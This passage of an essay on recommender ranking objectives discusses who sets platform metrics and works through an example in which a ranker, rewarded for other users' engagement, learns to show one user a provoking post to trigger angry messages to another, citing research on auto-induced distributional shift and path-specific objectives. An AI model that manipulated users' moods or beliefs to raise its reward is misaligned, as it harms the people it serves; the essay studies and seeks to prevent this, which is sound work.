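In practice, company staff choose the measures, and executives decide which changes to launch. Haugen said of Facebook in her Senate testimony, "The metrics make the decision. Unfortunately that itself is a decision" (Election Law Blog). At the time, Zuckerberg controlled about 58% of the company's voting shares, so other shareholders could not overrule him.

A company's view of other users' interests can also change quickly, even when the measured effects on those users have not. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped using software that limited the spread of likely hoaxes in the US, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025). Meta's own analyses had found that the software could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. When asked about the decision, the company pointed to a letter in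 which Zuckerberg regretted having limited one news story and objected to government pressure to remove posts about COVID-19.

That history is also an argument against letting governments make the choice. Officials who set a weight on "civic quality" could use it to favour posts that suit them. Surveying users would spread the power more widely, but a majority might choose to ignore harm to a minority, and people who don't use the platform would have no say.

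Letting users choose their own ranking does not protect them from the effects of other users' choices. The policy brief notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a ranking option that is not based on profiling. Ana can use it to change what she sees, but Ben cannot change her feed. If she chooses the ranking that provokes her because she enjoys it, he will still receive her angry replies.

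### Steering one user to reach another

There is a serious argument for leaving other users out of the objective altogether. The system affects Ben partly through Ana, so rewarding it for Ben's response gives it an incentive to change what Ana feels and does.

Suppose the ranker can show Ana a guitar lesson or a taunt about her football club. Her engagement would be 0.50 with the lesson and 0.45 with the taunt. After the lesson, she sends Ben a friendly message with probability 0.2, and his response adds 0.20 to engagement. After the taunt, she sends him an angry message with probability 0.5, and his response adds 0.40. In her ordinary mood, she would have written to him about the taunt with probability 0.1.

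| What the ranker counts | Guitar lesson | Taunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's engagement | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ana's and Ben's engagement | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Both, with Ana's mood held fixed | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A local ranker shows Ana the lesson. Once Ben's engagement also counts, the ranker shows her the taunt even though she engages with it less, because making her angry is a good way to get a response from Ben. The system can do this without any concept of anger if it learns that certain posts shown to people like Ana are followed by activity from people like Ben.

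Counting Ben's welfare instead of his engagement solves this case. If an angry message lowers his welfare by 0.40, the taunt's total is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, and the lesson ranks higher. But the objective may still favor steering Ana. Suppose her messages usually bore Ben and lower his welfare by 0.10 on average. A post that makes her feel unwelcome might stop her writing and still score 0.45 on the platform's measure of her outcome, if that measure misses her loneliness. Its total would be 0.45, against 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 for the lesson, so the ranker would show her that post.

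*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing their inputs, for example by changing their users' interests. A system rewarded in training only for immediate results might have no tendency to do this. In simple simulations, the researchers added an outer process that compared several learners and kept the more successful ones. The learners then sometimes began to profit from changes they had caused. Regularly moving the learners between environments could prevent this, because a learner then no longer benefited from its own earlier influence.

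Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers first identify "delicate" things that a system should not use as a means, such as a person's beliefs or mood. They then train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through these things. In the last row of the table, which applies this idea to Ana, the taunt gets credit only for the message she would have sent in her ordinary mood, so the ranker gains nothing by making her angry.

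The method removes the ranker's incentive to change Ana's mood, but it also leaves out harm caused by changes in her mood. Suppose the taunt were worth 0.60 to Ana, and the ranker counted Ben's welfare. With her mood held fixed, the taunt would score 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.56 and beat the lesson's 0.54. Its true total, including the harm caused by the change in her mood, would be 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. Much of the contagion between users works through changes in feelings and beliefs, so an objective that ignores those paths would miss many effects a platform might want to count.

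In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining a good objective when a system can influence what people want. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious.

### What leaving the effects out can achieve

Ana's feed will still affect Ben if the platform ignores him. A local ranker that shows the taunt because Ana enjoys it will cause the same angry message as a ranker that shows it to provoke one. Leaving Ben out removes the incentive to select posts that influence him through Ana, but also any incentive to avoid them. Which matters more depends on how good the system is at finding such posts. A weak predictor might do most of its harm by accident, while a powerful one could find many ways of changing Ana that its designers never thought of.

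A platform can also select for steering without putting Ben in the ranking score. Choosing which version to launch works much like the outer process in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. If one version makes people more irritable and they spend more time in the app as a result, it will do well in tests and the platform will keep it, even though each version ranks posts only by their immediate effect on the viewer.

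A cluster-randomised test counts more of the responses from users' friends than a standard A/B test. A platform that judges the cluster test by engagement will therefore also favour versions that use Ana to get a response from Ben. Measuring cross-user effects more accurately can make the choice of outcome more important, because the platform gets better at increasing whatever it chooses to count.

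Some recommenders already show one user a post for someone else's benefit, as when LinkedIn's feed encourages authors or a platform tests a new video on its first viewers. Few people would call either practice manipulation. Neither depends on changing Ana, whereas the taunt works by changing her mood. The argument against counting effects on other users is strongest when those effects come from changing the user who sees the post.

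Downstream MSI rewarded the ranker for any engagement further down the chain, so it is a poor example of how to count effects on other users carefully. Someone who fears steering and someone who wants the platform to protect Ben could both support removing it. They would disagree about replacing it with a measure of Ben's welfare, which could prevent some of the harm but would give the ranker a new incentive to influence Ana.
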